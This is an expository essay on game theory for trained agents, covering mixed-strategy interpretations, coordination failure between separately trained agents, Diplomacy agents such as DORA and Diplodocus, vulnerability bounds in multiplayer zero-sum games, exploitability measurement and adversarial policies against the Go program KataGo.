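Aumann proposes that nobody randomises. Each player chooses a definite action, and the probabilities describe how uncertain the other players are about it. On this reading, 3/4 is the column player's degree of belief that the row player will choose top. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives conditions under which such beliefs form an equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that each knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other believes. The row player's payoffs alone would not be enough, which fits the calculation above.

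If 3/4 is a belief, it doesn't describe the row player's behaviour. A row player who always chooses top is acting rationally, and so is one who always chooses bottom. Osborne and Rubinstein criticise this reading because it predicts only that each player will choose some best response to the equilibrium beliefs. In this game, that prediction rules out nothing. Aumann and Brandenburger say that their framework describes what players do and believe but does not explain why.

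Harsanyi had earlier found a way for players to make definite choices that still occur with the right frequencies. Suppose the row player gets a small bonus for choosing top, which varies from game to game and is visible only to the row player. It chooses top when the bonus is large enough and bottom otherwise, so it always has a strict reason for its choice. The column player sees only that the row player chooses top about three quarters of the time. The bonus explains why the row player chose top in a particular game, but the column player's payoffs still explain why the frequency is close to 3/4, because otherwise the column player would not be nearly indifferent. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* tries to combine the older idea of concealment with this approach, using a model in which players differ in how likely they think their opponent is to discover their mixed strategy.

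Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan of action and the considerations that make it optimal. In this sense, the two agents above with identical policies have the same plan but different strategies. Recording what an agent does would reveal its plan. The considerations include what the co-player wants and is expected to do, so they can change when the co-player does, even if the plan stays the same.

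Unlike the players in this debate, a trained policy has probabilities we can read directly. If a network outputs 0.75 for top, it does randomise, whatever the column player believes. But the row player's reward doesn't explain why the probability stays at 0.75. As $p$ increases, the row player's payoff changes at the rate $3q - 1$, which is zero when $q = 1/3$, so the row player has no incentive to correct a drift up to $p = 0.8$. The correction starts with the column player, whose payoff changes with $q$ at the rate $3 - 4p$. At $p = 0.8$ this rate is negative, so the column player learns to play left less often, and then the row player learns to play top less often.

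With very small learning steps, the two probabilities circle around 3/4 and 1/3 without settling. If the column player stayed fixed at $q = 0.4$, the row player would learn to play top every time. *Epistemic game theory*, a handbook chapter, suggests that learning may justify Nash equilibrium more convincingly than assumptions about what players know. In this game, the simplest kind of learning produces the equilibrium only as an average, and only while both players keep learning.

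### Insisting and conceding

Having several equilibria creates a further difficulty when the players disagree about which is best. The standard example is a game about two people who want to go to a concert together but have different tastes:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both players choosing Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Stravinsky. The row player prefers the Bach equilibrium, and the column player prefers the Stravinsky equilibrium. A player "insists" when it chooses its own favourite and "concedes" when it chooses the other player's.

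In the Bach equilibrium, the row player insists because it expects the column player to concede, and the column player concedes because it expects the row player to insist. If the column player concedes with probability $c$, insisting earns the row player $2c$ and conceding earns it $1 - c$, so insisting is better only if $c$ is above 1/3. By the same calculation, conceding is better for the column player only if the row player insists with a probability above 2/3. The row player's preference for Bach isn't enough to explain why it insists, because the column player prefers Stravinsky just as strongly and still concedes.

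Suppose one training run ends in the Bach equilibrium and another in the Stravinsky equilibrium. If the row player from the first run, who learned to insist on Bach, meets the column player from the second, who learned to insist on Stravinsky, both get 0. The two players who learned to concede also get 0 if they meet, so an agent that learned to give way is no safer with a stranger than one that learned to insist.

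In the lever game, a rule that picks out one lever can suit both strangers because they want the same thing, but any rule that selects one of the two concerts favours one player. Treating the players alike leads to a third equilibrium, in which each insists on their preferred concert with probability 2/3. They attend the same concert only four times in nine and earn 2/3 each on average, less than either would earn by conceding to a player who always insisted.

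Osborne and Rubinstein mention a reading of this equilibrium in which each player's choice reflects its mood, "insisting or giving". They object that people usually have reasons for what they do, and that a change in some irrelevant factor could upset everyone's expectations. This reading fits a population of trained agents somewhat better. If two thirds of the available row players always insist because of how their training runs began, a column player that meets one at random faces the equilibrium mix, although no row player randomises. It would then be wrong to say that any one of these row players insists two thirds of the time, because that frequency describes only the population.

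A shared signal can settle the conflict fairly. If both players see the same coin and choose Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, they each earn 1.5 on average, and neither gains by choosing differently if the other follows the coin. Aumann calls this a *correlated equilibrium*. If the players toss separate coins, they match only half the time and average 0.75 each. MacQueen and Wright point out that agents learning together can become correlated through their shared history of play, without any coin. A new co-player has no access to that history.

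In chicken, conceding is the safer choice. In Aumann's version, both players get 6 if both concede and 0 if both insist. If only one insists, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. Insisting is the best reply only if the other player concedes more than two thirds of the time. Conceding earns at least 2 whatever the other player does, and no strategy guarantees more. A policy that concedes to guarantee itself at least 2 therefore has a reason that holds with any co-player, whereas insisting because the other will concede depends on who the co-player is. In the concert game, no such guarantee can explain either choice, because either can earn 0.

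### Dominant strategies

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that players must consider their opponents' payoffs and rationality to work out the consequences of their own strategies. A player with a dominant strategy can choose what to do without considering either. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a co-player who cooperates with probability $c$, defecting earns $1 + 4c$ and cooperating earns $3c$. The difference is $1 + c$, so defecting is better by at least 1 for any value of $c$.

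Defecting is the row player's best reply whatever the column player's strategy or payoffs, so this explanation of why an agent defects holds for every co-player. The agent's score still depends on the co-player, because defecting earns 5 against a player who cooperates and 1 against a player who defects. An agent that scored 5 in training and 1 after deployment may have been right to defect both times, for the same reason.

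By contrast, the minimax strategy's payoff of 2/3 in the first game of this section transfers, but the strategy is a best reply only to a column player who plays left with probability exactly 1/3.

| Strategy | Lowest payoff | Highest payoff | Best reply to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 5 | Every co-player |
| Minimax mix (top with probability 1/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 | Only $q = 1/3$ |
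| Equilibrium mix (top with probability 3/4) | 1/4 | 3/2 | Only $q = 1/3$ |

A dominant strategy also has the highest guaranteed payoff, since it does at least as well as any other strategy against every co-player, including the worst one. Defecting guarantees 1, and no strategy can earn more against a co-player who defects. Dominance therefore supports both a guarantee and a reason for the action, but most games don't have a dominant strategy.

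Even a shared signal cannot make a player give up a dominant strategy. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other gets 0. If the players tossed a coin to decide which one should defect, they would average 3 each, more than from always cooperating. But the player told to cooperate would know that the other was about to defect, and could get 1 instead of 0 by defecting too.

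### Repetition removes dominance

Suppose the same two players play the prisoner's dilemma 100 times with the original payoffs. An action can now affect what the co-player does later. For example, a co-player using tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. The totals for three strategies are as follows.

| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against a player who always defects |
|---|---|---|
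| Always defect | 104 | 100 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 0 |
| Cooperate for 99 rounds, then defect | 302 | 1 |

To earn the maximum possible payoff, a strategy has to cooperate in the first round against tit-for-tat, where the maximum is 302, and defect in the first round against a player who always defects, where it is 100. No strategy can do both, so the repeated game has no dominant strategy.

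In the last round, defecting is still better whatever the co-player does, because there is no later round for it to affect. This argument doesn't automatically extend back to the start, because defecting in round 99 is sure to be better only if it leaves the co-player's move in round 100 unchanged. That condition holds if the co-player has followed the same reasoning and will defect in round 100 anyway, but not if it plays tit-for-tat, which responds to a defection in round 99 by defecting in round 100. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that cooperates in round 99 and then defects earns 3 + 5 = 8 in the last two rounds, while one that defects in both earns 5 + 1 = 6. The explanation "it defects because defecting is always better" transfers to any co-player in the last round, but in every earlier round it depends on what the co-player will do next.

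## More than two players: why zero-sum alone is not enough

In the coordination game, two players each get 1 if they choose the same letter and 0 otherwise. The game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no choices and gets −2 when the first two match and 0 when they don't. This doesn't change the first two players' options or payoffs. If one learned to choose a and the other learned to choose b, they still get 0 when paired.

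Any two-player game can be made into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a passive player whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. In the game where the row player's equilibrium strategy is to play top three quarters of the time, the row player still earns 2/3 in equilibrium after this change, and the column player can still cut that to 1/4 by always playing right, without lowering its own payoff. With three or more players, a game being zero-sum therefore doesn't restrict how the interests of any two of them relate.

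In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player loses, the other gains. Here, the row player loses 5/12, but all of it goes to the passive player, whose average payoff rises from −17/12 to −1, and none goes to the column player.

Equilibria also stop being interchangeable. Brown and Sandholm (2019), whose program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player Texas hold 'em, illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Each of the infinitely many evenly spaced arrangements is an equilibrium. On a clock face, three players could stand at 12, 4 and 8, or at 1, 5 and 9. If two players take 12 and 4 from the first arrangement and the third takes 1 from the second, the third stands one hour from its nearest neighbour instead of four. Facebook AI, which worked on Pluribus, points out that a player in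 such a game can lose while playing an exact equilibrium strategy.

### One training method, two versions of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player who controls 18 of them wins. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. The scores always add up to 1, so Diplomacy is a constant-sum game, and seven equally good players average 1/7, or 14.3%. On each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously. In the *no-press* version, they exchange no messages.

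Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained agents for this game and for France vs. Austria, a popular two-player version with the same map and rules. Their method, DORA, uses self-play and no human data. On every turn, it considers a limited set of actions for each player, uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are, and computes an approximate equilibrium for that turn. It plays this equilibrium and trains its networks on the result. It also searches for better actions outside this set. The researchers prove that an idealised version of the core procedure converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but they have no such proof for seven players.

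In the two-player game, DORA played 26 games against five leading human players, including the one ranked first on a popular Diplomacy website. The players could practise against it beforehand as often as they liked. DORA averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own random choices. It won all 13 of its games as Austria. As France, which is much harder to play, it scored 66% after the correction.

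In the seven-player game, the researchers put one agent among six copies of a different agent. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead.

| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |

In a two-player constant-sum game, if one agent scores below parity, the other scores above it. Here, DORA and SearchBot each score below parity when alone among copies of the other. Which of them is stronger therefore depends on who fills the remaining seats. Even the two DORA runs, which used the same method with different random seeds, each did badly among copies of the other.

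### Why support orders must match

A single unit usually cannot dislodge another unit that stays where it is. It needs support from a neighbouring unit, which may belong to a different player. The support order has no effect unless it names the exact move it supports.

Suppose Germany and Austria can take a province from Russia only by working together. Germany can attack with Austria's support, or Austria can attack with Germany's support. If both attack, or both give support, Russia keeps the province. Germany and Austria both want to coordinate, but each may prefer to take the province itself, much as in the concert game. The payoffs of the whole game still add up to a constant because Russia loses what the other two gain.

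Bakhtin and colleagues explain that each way of coordinating may be its own stable equilibrium. If Germany always attacks in this situation, Austria's best move is to support the attack. An Austrian agent trained with that Germany will still give support when it meets a Germany that also gives support, and its order will achieve nothing. The explanation "Austria supports this attack because that is how to take the province" is therefore true only when Austria is paired with a Germany that attacks. The claim that Russia's province cannot fall to a single unsupported attack depends only on the rules and the position on the board.

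### Was the seven-player agent undertrained?

Another explanation for the low scores is that the seven-player agent needed more training. Seven-player games last four to five times as long as two-player games, and computing each equilibrium takes about three times as many operations. The researchers therefore used a smaller network and left the search for additional actions out of the first stage of training.

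Some evidence supports this explanation. An agent trained from scratch without the additional search scored 3.5% among six SearchBots after 300,000 updates. A further 60,000 updates with the search raised its score to 8.0%. DORA scored 11.0% after 600,000 updates. More training might well remove part of DORA's shortfall.

But lack of training does not easily explain the results between separate DORA runs. Two agents with the same training should be about equally strong, so if only strength mattered, each should score about 14.3% among copies of the other, but they scored 7.5% and 3.2%. SearchBot's score of 1.1% also shows that DORA was not weak in every setting.

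More training also made some agents worse with unfamiliar players. One agent started from human games and, while training with itself, kept using a policy learned from those games to propose actions. Among six SearchBots, which played more like humans, it scored 36.3% after 50,000 updates, 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. Even at its best, it scored only 3.2% among six DORAs.

These results don't prove that the agents reached different equilibria, and Bakhtin and colleagues claim only that the results suggest it. Each agent might instead have been unprepared for positions that its own style of play never produced, which would also lower its score against unfamiliar players. Even the two-player agent was some way from equilibrium, since agents trained specifically to exploit it beat it in most games. Under either explanation, the seven-player agent's score depended heavily on which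 players it faced.

### Training to fit human players

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, introduced an agent called Diplodocus. It also learns by self-play, but during the search for an equilibrium each player pays a penalty for moving away from human play. Player $i$ maximises

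$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

where $\tau_i$ is a policy that imitates human games and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from it. A large $\lambda_i$ keeps the player close to human habits, while a small one lets it pursue its payoff. The search draws $\lambda_i$ at random for each player, so it models a population that ranges from closely human to more ruthless play. Diplodocus itself then acts with a small $\lambda_i$. It expects others to behave roughly like people but is freer to exploit what it expects.

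Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, took part in a tournament of 200 games. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Each of the four agents played 50 games. Two were versions of Diplodocus trained with different values of $\lambda_i$. Another, BRBot, was trained to be a best response to the policy that imitates humans.

| Agent | Average score | Standard error |
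|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points |

The errors are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best humans. But DORA, whose method had beaten top players at the two-player game, was only about average in this mixed group. Its smaller network probably doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers retrained DORA with the same network design as Diplodocus and tested both among a variety of AI agents, DORA scored 13% and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

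Bakhtin and colleagues also tracked how well each agent's policy predicted human moves during training. Agents without the penalty drifted away from human play, including one that had started from it. Diplodocus-High raised its score while continuing to predict human moves well. This is good evidence that the penalty helped the agent remain compatible with people, which makes some explanations of its moves hold across more groups of players. If Diplodocus supports an attack because people in that position usually do, the explanation should hold among players with similar habits, though it needn't hold among six DORAs. The penalty favors play that suits a particular population, and the proof that the method's policies converge to an equilibrium is again for two-player zero-sum games.

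### A player who can lose 2β without anyone making a mistake

In Diplomacy, a newcomer may have learned a different equilibrium from the other players. A player can also do worse when the players it trained with deviate from an equilibrium without lowering their own payoffs. MacQueen and Wright show this in Offense-Defense, a three-player zero-sum game.

Player 0 can relax or defend. Players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or the other attacker. An attack on player 0 takes an amount β from it if it relaxes and nothing if it defends. An attack between players 1 and 2 takes β from the victim if the victim is attacking player 0. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out.

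| Player 0 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs to 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxes | Attacks 2 | Attacks 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Relaxes | Attacks 0 | Attacks 1 | −β, 0, β |
| Relaxes | Attacks 0 | Attacks 0 | −2β, β, β |
| Defends | Attacks 0 | Attacks 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The top row is an equilibrium. If player 1 alone attacks player 0, it gains β from the attack but loses β to player 2, so it has no reason to switch. The same goes for player 2. Player 0 has no reason to defend, because nobody attacks it.

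Suppose player 1 turns on player 0 anyway, which leaves player 1's payoff at 0. Player 2 can then turn on player 0 as well and keep the β it was getting from player 1. Neither player loses anything by its own switch, but player 0 loses 2β and the other two gain β each. Player 0's vulnerability is therefore 2β, which can be arbitrarily large.

Player 0 could have guaranteed itself a score of 0 by defending. But while players 1 and 2 fight each other, relaxing also earns 0, so self-play gives player 0 no reason to prefer defending, and its training score doesn't show which action it learned. The explanation that player 0 relaxes because attacking it isn't worthwhile is true only while players 1 and 2 keep fighting each other.

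### When separate pairs restore a guarantee

Offense-Defense has a simple structure in one respect. Every player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games:

$$u_i(s) = \sum_{j \ne i} u_{ij}(s_i, s_j).$$

In a *polymatrix game*, players play in pairs, and each player $i$ uses the same strategy $s_i$ in all of its pair games. If the two players' payoffs in every pair game add up to a constant, the whole game is a *constant-sum polymatrix game*.

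This structure solves a problem that arises before any new player appears. With more than two players, the *no-regret* self-play algorithms that MacQueen and Wright study need not reach a Nash equilibrium. No regret means that, in the long run, no player would have averaged noticeably more by always playing the same action. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), which treats the alignment of language models as a game, notes that self-play can learn an equilibrium efficiently in the two-player version, but that no general guarantee exists with more players.

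No-regret players do reach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which their choices may depend on one another through their shared history. In one of MacQueen and Wright's examples, two players get 1 and 0 if both choose a, 0 and 1 if both choose b, and −1 each if they differ. If they always match, half the time on a and half on b, each averages 0.5. If they keep the same frequencies but choose independently, each averages −0.25. The first player could then raise its average to 0 by always choosing a, and the second by always choosing b, so their separate strategies are not an equilibrium.

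In a constant-sum polymatrix game, losing the correlation does no such harm, because the players' separate average strategies always form a Nash equilibrium. But Offense-Defense is also a constant-sum polymatrix game, and a player in it can still be vulnerable to new opponents, so this property is not enough to protect a player from them.

In Offense-Defense, player 0 relaxes, and player 1 could gain β by attacking it if we consider only the game between those two. Player 1 doesn't attack because of the threat from player 2, which belongs to a different pair. MacQueen and Wright therefore add a condition called *subgame stability*. An equilibrium is γ-subgame stable if no player could gain more than γ in any one pair game, considered alone, by changing its strategy. The equilibrium in Offense-Defense is β-subgame stable.

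Most games don't split exactly into pairs. MacQueen and Wright therefore compare a game with a constant-sum polymatrix game that approximates it. They write δ for the largest amount by which any player's payoff differs between the two games, over all combinations of strategies. If equilibria of the approximating game, including approximate ones, are γ-subgame stable, then a strategy learned by no-regret self-play in a game with $n$ players satisfies

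$$\mathrm{Vul}_i(s, S_{-i}) \le (n-1)\gamma + 2\delta.$$

Here $S_{-i}$ contains every combination of strategies that the other players could choose independently. The approximate equilibria matter because a strategy learned in the real game may only be close to an equilibrium of the approximating game.

The proof starts from the definition of vulnerability, which is the training payoff minus the worst payoff with new co-players. Write $\check u$ for payoffs in the approximating game. Replacing $u$ by $\check u$ changes each of those two payoffs by at most δ, so

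$$\mathrm{Vul}_i(s, S_{-i}) \le \check u_i(s) - \min_{s'_{-i}} \check u_i(s_i, s'_{-i}) + 2\delta.$$

Now split $\check u_i$ into its pair games. Player $j$ affects player $i$ only through the game between the two of them, so the other players can do their worst without coordinating. The minimum of the sum is the sum of the separate minimums:

$$\mathrm{Vul}_i(s, S_{-i}) \le \sum_{j \ne i} \Big( \check u_{ij}(s_i, s_j) - \min_{s'_j} \check u_{ij}(s_i, s'_j) \Big) + 2\delta.$$

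In each pair game, player $j$ can gain at most γ by switching. The pair game is constant-sum, so player $i$ can lose at most γ as a result. There are at most $n - 1$ pairs, which gives the bound.

This lets the argument from two-player zero-sum games work again, applied to each pair of players separately. With $n = 2$ and no approximation error, an exact equilibrium has a vulnerability of 0, as the minimax theorem implies. In Offense-Defense, $γ = β$ and $δ = 0$, so the bound is $2β$, which is exactly what player 0 can lose.

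### Games that split only among sensible players

A game may fail to split into pairs because of moves that no good player makes. In MacQueen and Wright's game Bad Card, a dealer gives a bad card to one of three players and good cards to the other two. If the player with the bad card stays in, they lose β if at least one other player stays in and win β if both others fold.

For the player with the bad card, player 1's fold is worth 2β if player 2 also folds and nothing if player 2 stays in. The payoffs can't be a sum of separate contributions, as a polymatrix game requires, because the effect of player 1's decision depends on player 2's. But folding a good card is a mistake, and once MacQueen and Wright remove that option, the game is exactly polymatrix.

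Another version of the bound covers only strategies that the players' self-play algorithms can produce. It requires the game to be close to a constant-sum polymatrix game only for combinations of those strategies, and subgame stability to hold only for the agent's own training outcomes. This version bounds the agent's vulnerability only against opponents that also learned by self-play.

Diplomacy's support orders have the same feature as Bad Card. Whether Germany's attack costs Russia a province depends on whether Austria's order supports it. But removing bad moves would not help in the earlier example, because letting Germany attack and letting Austria attack are both sensible arrangements. This is a reason to expect a poor fit, but MacQueen and Wright did not estimate δ or γ for Diplomacy.

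### Leduc poker and Tiny Hanabi

Poker programs, of which Pluribus is the best known, have done well against several opponents at once without the kind of guarantee available in two-player zero-sum games. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) describe an agent that plays an exact equilibrium strategy in a three-player game with hidden information and defeats a variety of realistic opponents. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that self-play works in multiplayer Texas hold 'em because good players keep to a part of the game where δ and γ are low.

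Texas hold 'em is too large to check this directly, so they tested a three-player version of Leduc poker. The game has an eight-card deck, one private card per player, one public card, and two rounds of betting. They trained 900 sets of strategies with the self-play algorithm CFR+, from different random starting points, and divided them into 30 groups of 30. For each group, they used gradient descent to find a constant-sum polymatrix game that fitted the payoffs well and was stable in each pair.

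On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of $2 \times 0.004 + 2 \times 0.009 = 0.026$ for three players. To see how tight the bounds were, MacQueen and Wright played the strategies in each group against one another and recorded the largest vulnerability. The bounds were between 1.89 and 3.05 times the measured vulnerability, and 2.51 times on average. A strategy from one run could therefore play against opponents from other runs and lose very little.

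The result covers only opponents that learned in the same way, because all the strategies came from CFR+. The strategies within each group were also fairly similar. The most different pair in each group was between 0.21 and 0.26 apart, on a scale where 0 means that two sets of strategies lead to the same distribution of outcomes and 1 means that they have no outcomes in common. The experiment did not test opponents that play badly or learned from human games, or two opponents that try to make the third player lose. A good fit in Leduc poker also does not establish a good fit in Texas hold 'em, which remains a conjecture.

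MacQueen and Wright repeated the analysis on Tiny Hanabi, a game in which strangers should do badly. Player 1 sees whether the randomly dealt hand is A or B and gives one of two signals. Players 2 and 3 then each choose an action. All three players get 1 if both actions match the hand, and 0 otherwise. As with hints in full-size Hanabi, either signal can come to mean either hand.

Over 30 training runs, each convention emerged in some groups of players. When players from incompatible runs met, they failed to coordinate, and the largest vulnerability was about 1. The best approximation found had δ = 0.5 and γ close to 0, so the bound was also about 1.

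| Game | δ | γ | Bound | Largest measured vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker (averages) | 0.009 | 0.004 | about 0.026 | about 0.01 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 0.5 | about 0 | about 1 | about 1 |

γ is low in Tiny Hanabi because the approximating game gave every player 0.5 whatever happened, so no player could gain by switching. This is not a sign of safety, because the approximation left out how the players' actions affect their payoffs. δ measures how much it left out, so reporting γ alone would hide the problem.

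A researcher could also try to certify individual strategies instead of whole games. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) considers programs that recompute part of their strategy during play, as Pluribus does. According to the paper, earlier safety guarantees for this method require either two opposing sides or a device that correlates the players' choices. The paper offers a guarantee that requires neither and covers any number of players, but it depends on quantities that must be computed for each change to the strategy. A claim based on this guarantee would have to include those quantities, since they can't be determined just from the number of players and the fact that the game is zero-sum.

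### Even an equal share may be out of reach

Many multiplayer games, including poker and Mahjong, are *symmetric* once the players draw their seats at random. The rules then favour nobody, so at least an equal share of the total payoff seems a modest goal for an agent. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy secures an equal share against any opponent. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that guaranteeing this share can be impossible with more players.

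Their simplest example is a vote among three players, who each choose 0 or 1. If all agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the third gets −1. The table shows what one player earns, depending on what the other two choose.

| Player's strategy | Both others choose 0 | Both others choose 1 | The others disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Always 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
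| Toss a fair coin | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

All three strategies belong to an equilibrium in which everyone plays the same way and averages 0, the equal share, but none of them guarantees that average. The most a player can guarantee is −1/2, by tossing a coin. The other two players can limit the player to that without a secret agreement if they come from a group where everyone chooses 0 or everyone chooses 1.

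If the player knew which group it was in, it could copy the others. When all players in a symmetric zero-sum game use the same strategy, they have the same expected payoff, which must be 0 because the payoffs sum to 0. Ge and colleagues therefore look for conditions under which an agent can learn enough about its opponents in time. They prove that an agent cannot always secure an equal share if its opponents use different strategies from one another, or if the opponents can change a shared strategy arbitrarily fast. For opponents whose shared strategy changes slowly enough, Ge and colleagues give algorithms that come close to an equal share over many games.

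The assumption that all opponents share a strategy approximately holds on an online platform that draws opponents at random from a large pool. If the pool has $N$ people, each game has $n$ players and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, an agent's expected payoff against random opponents differs from its expected payoff against copies of the pool's average strategy by at most $2(n-2)^2/N$. For a six-player game and a pool of 10,000 people, this bound is 0.0032. A large pool is also unlikely to change quickly in response to one agent.

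Ge and colleagues then tested self-play under these favourable conditions, with opponents whose shared strategy never changed. In the voting game, the opponents chose 1 with probability 0.51, so always choosing 1 produced a small average gain and always choosing 0 a small average loss. Over 100 runs, self-play from scratch settled on 0 in 52% of cases. Starting from an exact copy of the opponents' strategy reduced this only to 48%, and adding a penalty for moving away from that strategy left it between 42% and 50%. Hedge, an algorithm that trained directly against the opponents and shifted probability towards actions that had done well, chose 1 every time.

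The stakes in that experiment were small, about 0.01 per game either way, but they were much larger in a 30-player game where an action's value depends on how many players choose action A. When more than a fifth of players choose A, B beats A and A beats C. Otherwise, C beats B and B beats A. If everyone chooses C, nobody gains by switching, and every version of self-play ended up choosing C. But the opponents mostly chose A or B, so an agent that chose C lost to both, and few other players shared the loss. It lost an average of 12.67 per game, while Hedge learned to choose B and won an average of 1.

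Ge and colleagues describe the game as having only one equilibrium, so this failure did not come from a choice between several. Self-play found that equilibrium and lost because its opponents were not playing it. The researchers built both games to expose weaknesses, and they left out the search that real game-playing systems add to self-play, so the results don't predict how often such failures occur in poker or Mahjong. Hedge offered no useful payoff guarantee either, since opponents chosen to exploit its final strategies could beat them easily. Hedge succeeded by learning what its particular opponents did, so an explanation of its success has to mention them.

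## Trained agents only approximate equilibrium

An equilibrium strategy for a two-player zero-sum game guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent, but a trained network is seldom an exact equilibrium strategy. Rewards shaped its play only in situations that arose with its training co-players. A new co-player may lead it into other situations, where it may play badly.

An agent may fail with a new co-player because its training had poor *coverage*, meaning it visited too few of the situations that can arise. The agent then reaches an unfamiliar position and misses a good move that a competent player would find. The lever game has a different problem. An agent that has learned to pull lever 7 earns nothing with a partner who pulls lever 3, and more practice would not help, because pulling lever 7 is already the perfect reply to its old partner. That dependence on the partner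 comes from the structure of the game.

### Exploitability

For a two-player zero-sum game with value $v$, the *exploitability* of a strategy $x$ is the amount by which its worst-case payoff falls short of $v$:

$$\varepsilon(x) = v - \min_{y} u(x, y).$$

No opponent can push the payoff below its minimum, so

$$u(x, y) \ge \min_{y'} u(x, y') = v - \varepsilon(x) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The strategy still guarantees a payoff against every opponent, but the guarantee is lower by $\varepsilon$. In the earlier game with rows U and D, the value is 0.2 and the minimax strategy plays U with probability 0.4. If a network instead learns to play U with probability 0.45, it earns 0.35 against c1, 0.1 against c2 and 1.35 against c3. Its guaranteed payoff is therefore 0.1, so its exploitability, the shortfall from the value, is also 0.1.

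Calculating $\varepsilon$ requires the opponent that does best against $x$. In a large game, researchers usually freeze the agent and train an *exploiter* against it. If the exploiter learns the strategy $\hat y$, the agent's payoff $u(x, \hat y)$ is at least the true minimum, so

$$v - u(x, \hat y) \le \varepsilon(x).$$

The measured shortfall is therefore only a lower bound. An exploiter that got stuck choosing c1 and c2 equally often would leave the network described above with a payoff of 0.225. That is more than the value of the game, so the network would appear to have no weakness.

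Published figures also follow different definitions. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, the current payoff cancels out, which leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\max_{x'} u(x', y) - \min_{y'} u(x, y')\Big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\varepsilon(x) + \varepsilon(y)\big),$$

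where $\varepsilon(y)$ is the column player's shortfall. One player's exploitability can therefore be up to twice the published number.

According to *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), agents with low but positive exploitability tend to win reliably in complex games. However, an agent can win reliably and still be highly exploitable.

### DORA's exploiters

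DORA beat leading human players at two-player Diplomacy, but Bakhtin and colleagues trained three exploiters that beat it. They also tested two of the exploiters against a version of DORA that searched for additional actions during play.

| Exploiter | Win rate against DORA | With added search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard actor-critic learner | 77.0% | not tested |
| DORA's own networks, retrained to find a best response | 90.5% | 85.8% |
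| The same, but learning only to evaluate positions | 65.7% | 60.5% |

If the exploiters played both sides equally often, the value of the game is 50%, and the best exploiter's results put DORA's exploitability at at least 40.5 of a possible 50 percentage points. With only the actor-critic exploiter, the researchers would have measured 27 points. A better exploiter might raise the figure further.

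Bakhtin and colleagues did not find the result especially surprising. They point out that in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, exploiting a fixed agent is much easier than training an agent that is hard to exploit. In matching pennies, for example, if the row player shows heads 60% of the time instead of the equilibrium 50%, the column player can earn 0.2 per game by always showing tails, without having to balance any probabilities itself.

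### Adversarial policies in Go

Go is a game of perfect information, so a perfect player would not need to randomise, and badly balanced probabilities cannot explain a weakness in a Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, nevertheless found a serious weakness in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

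Amateurs can beat the adversary, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The adversary wins by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudges, where KataGo loses a large group of stones. An exact equilibrium strategy could not lose like this, because it would score at least 50% against anyone if the players alternated colours. The adversary's approach also beats other superhuman Go programs, and human experts can use it without a computer's help.

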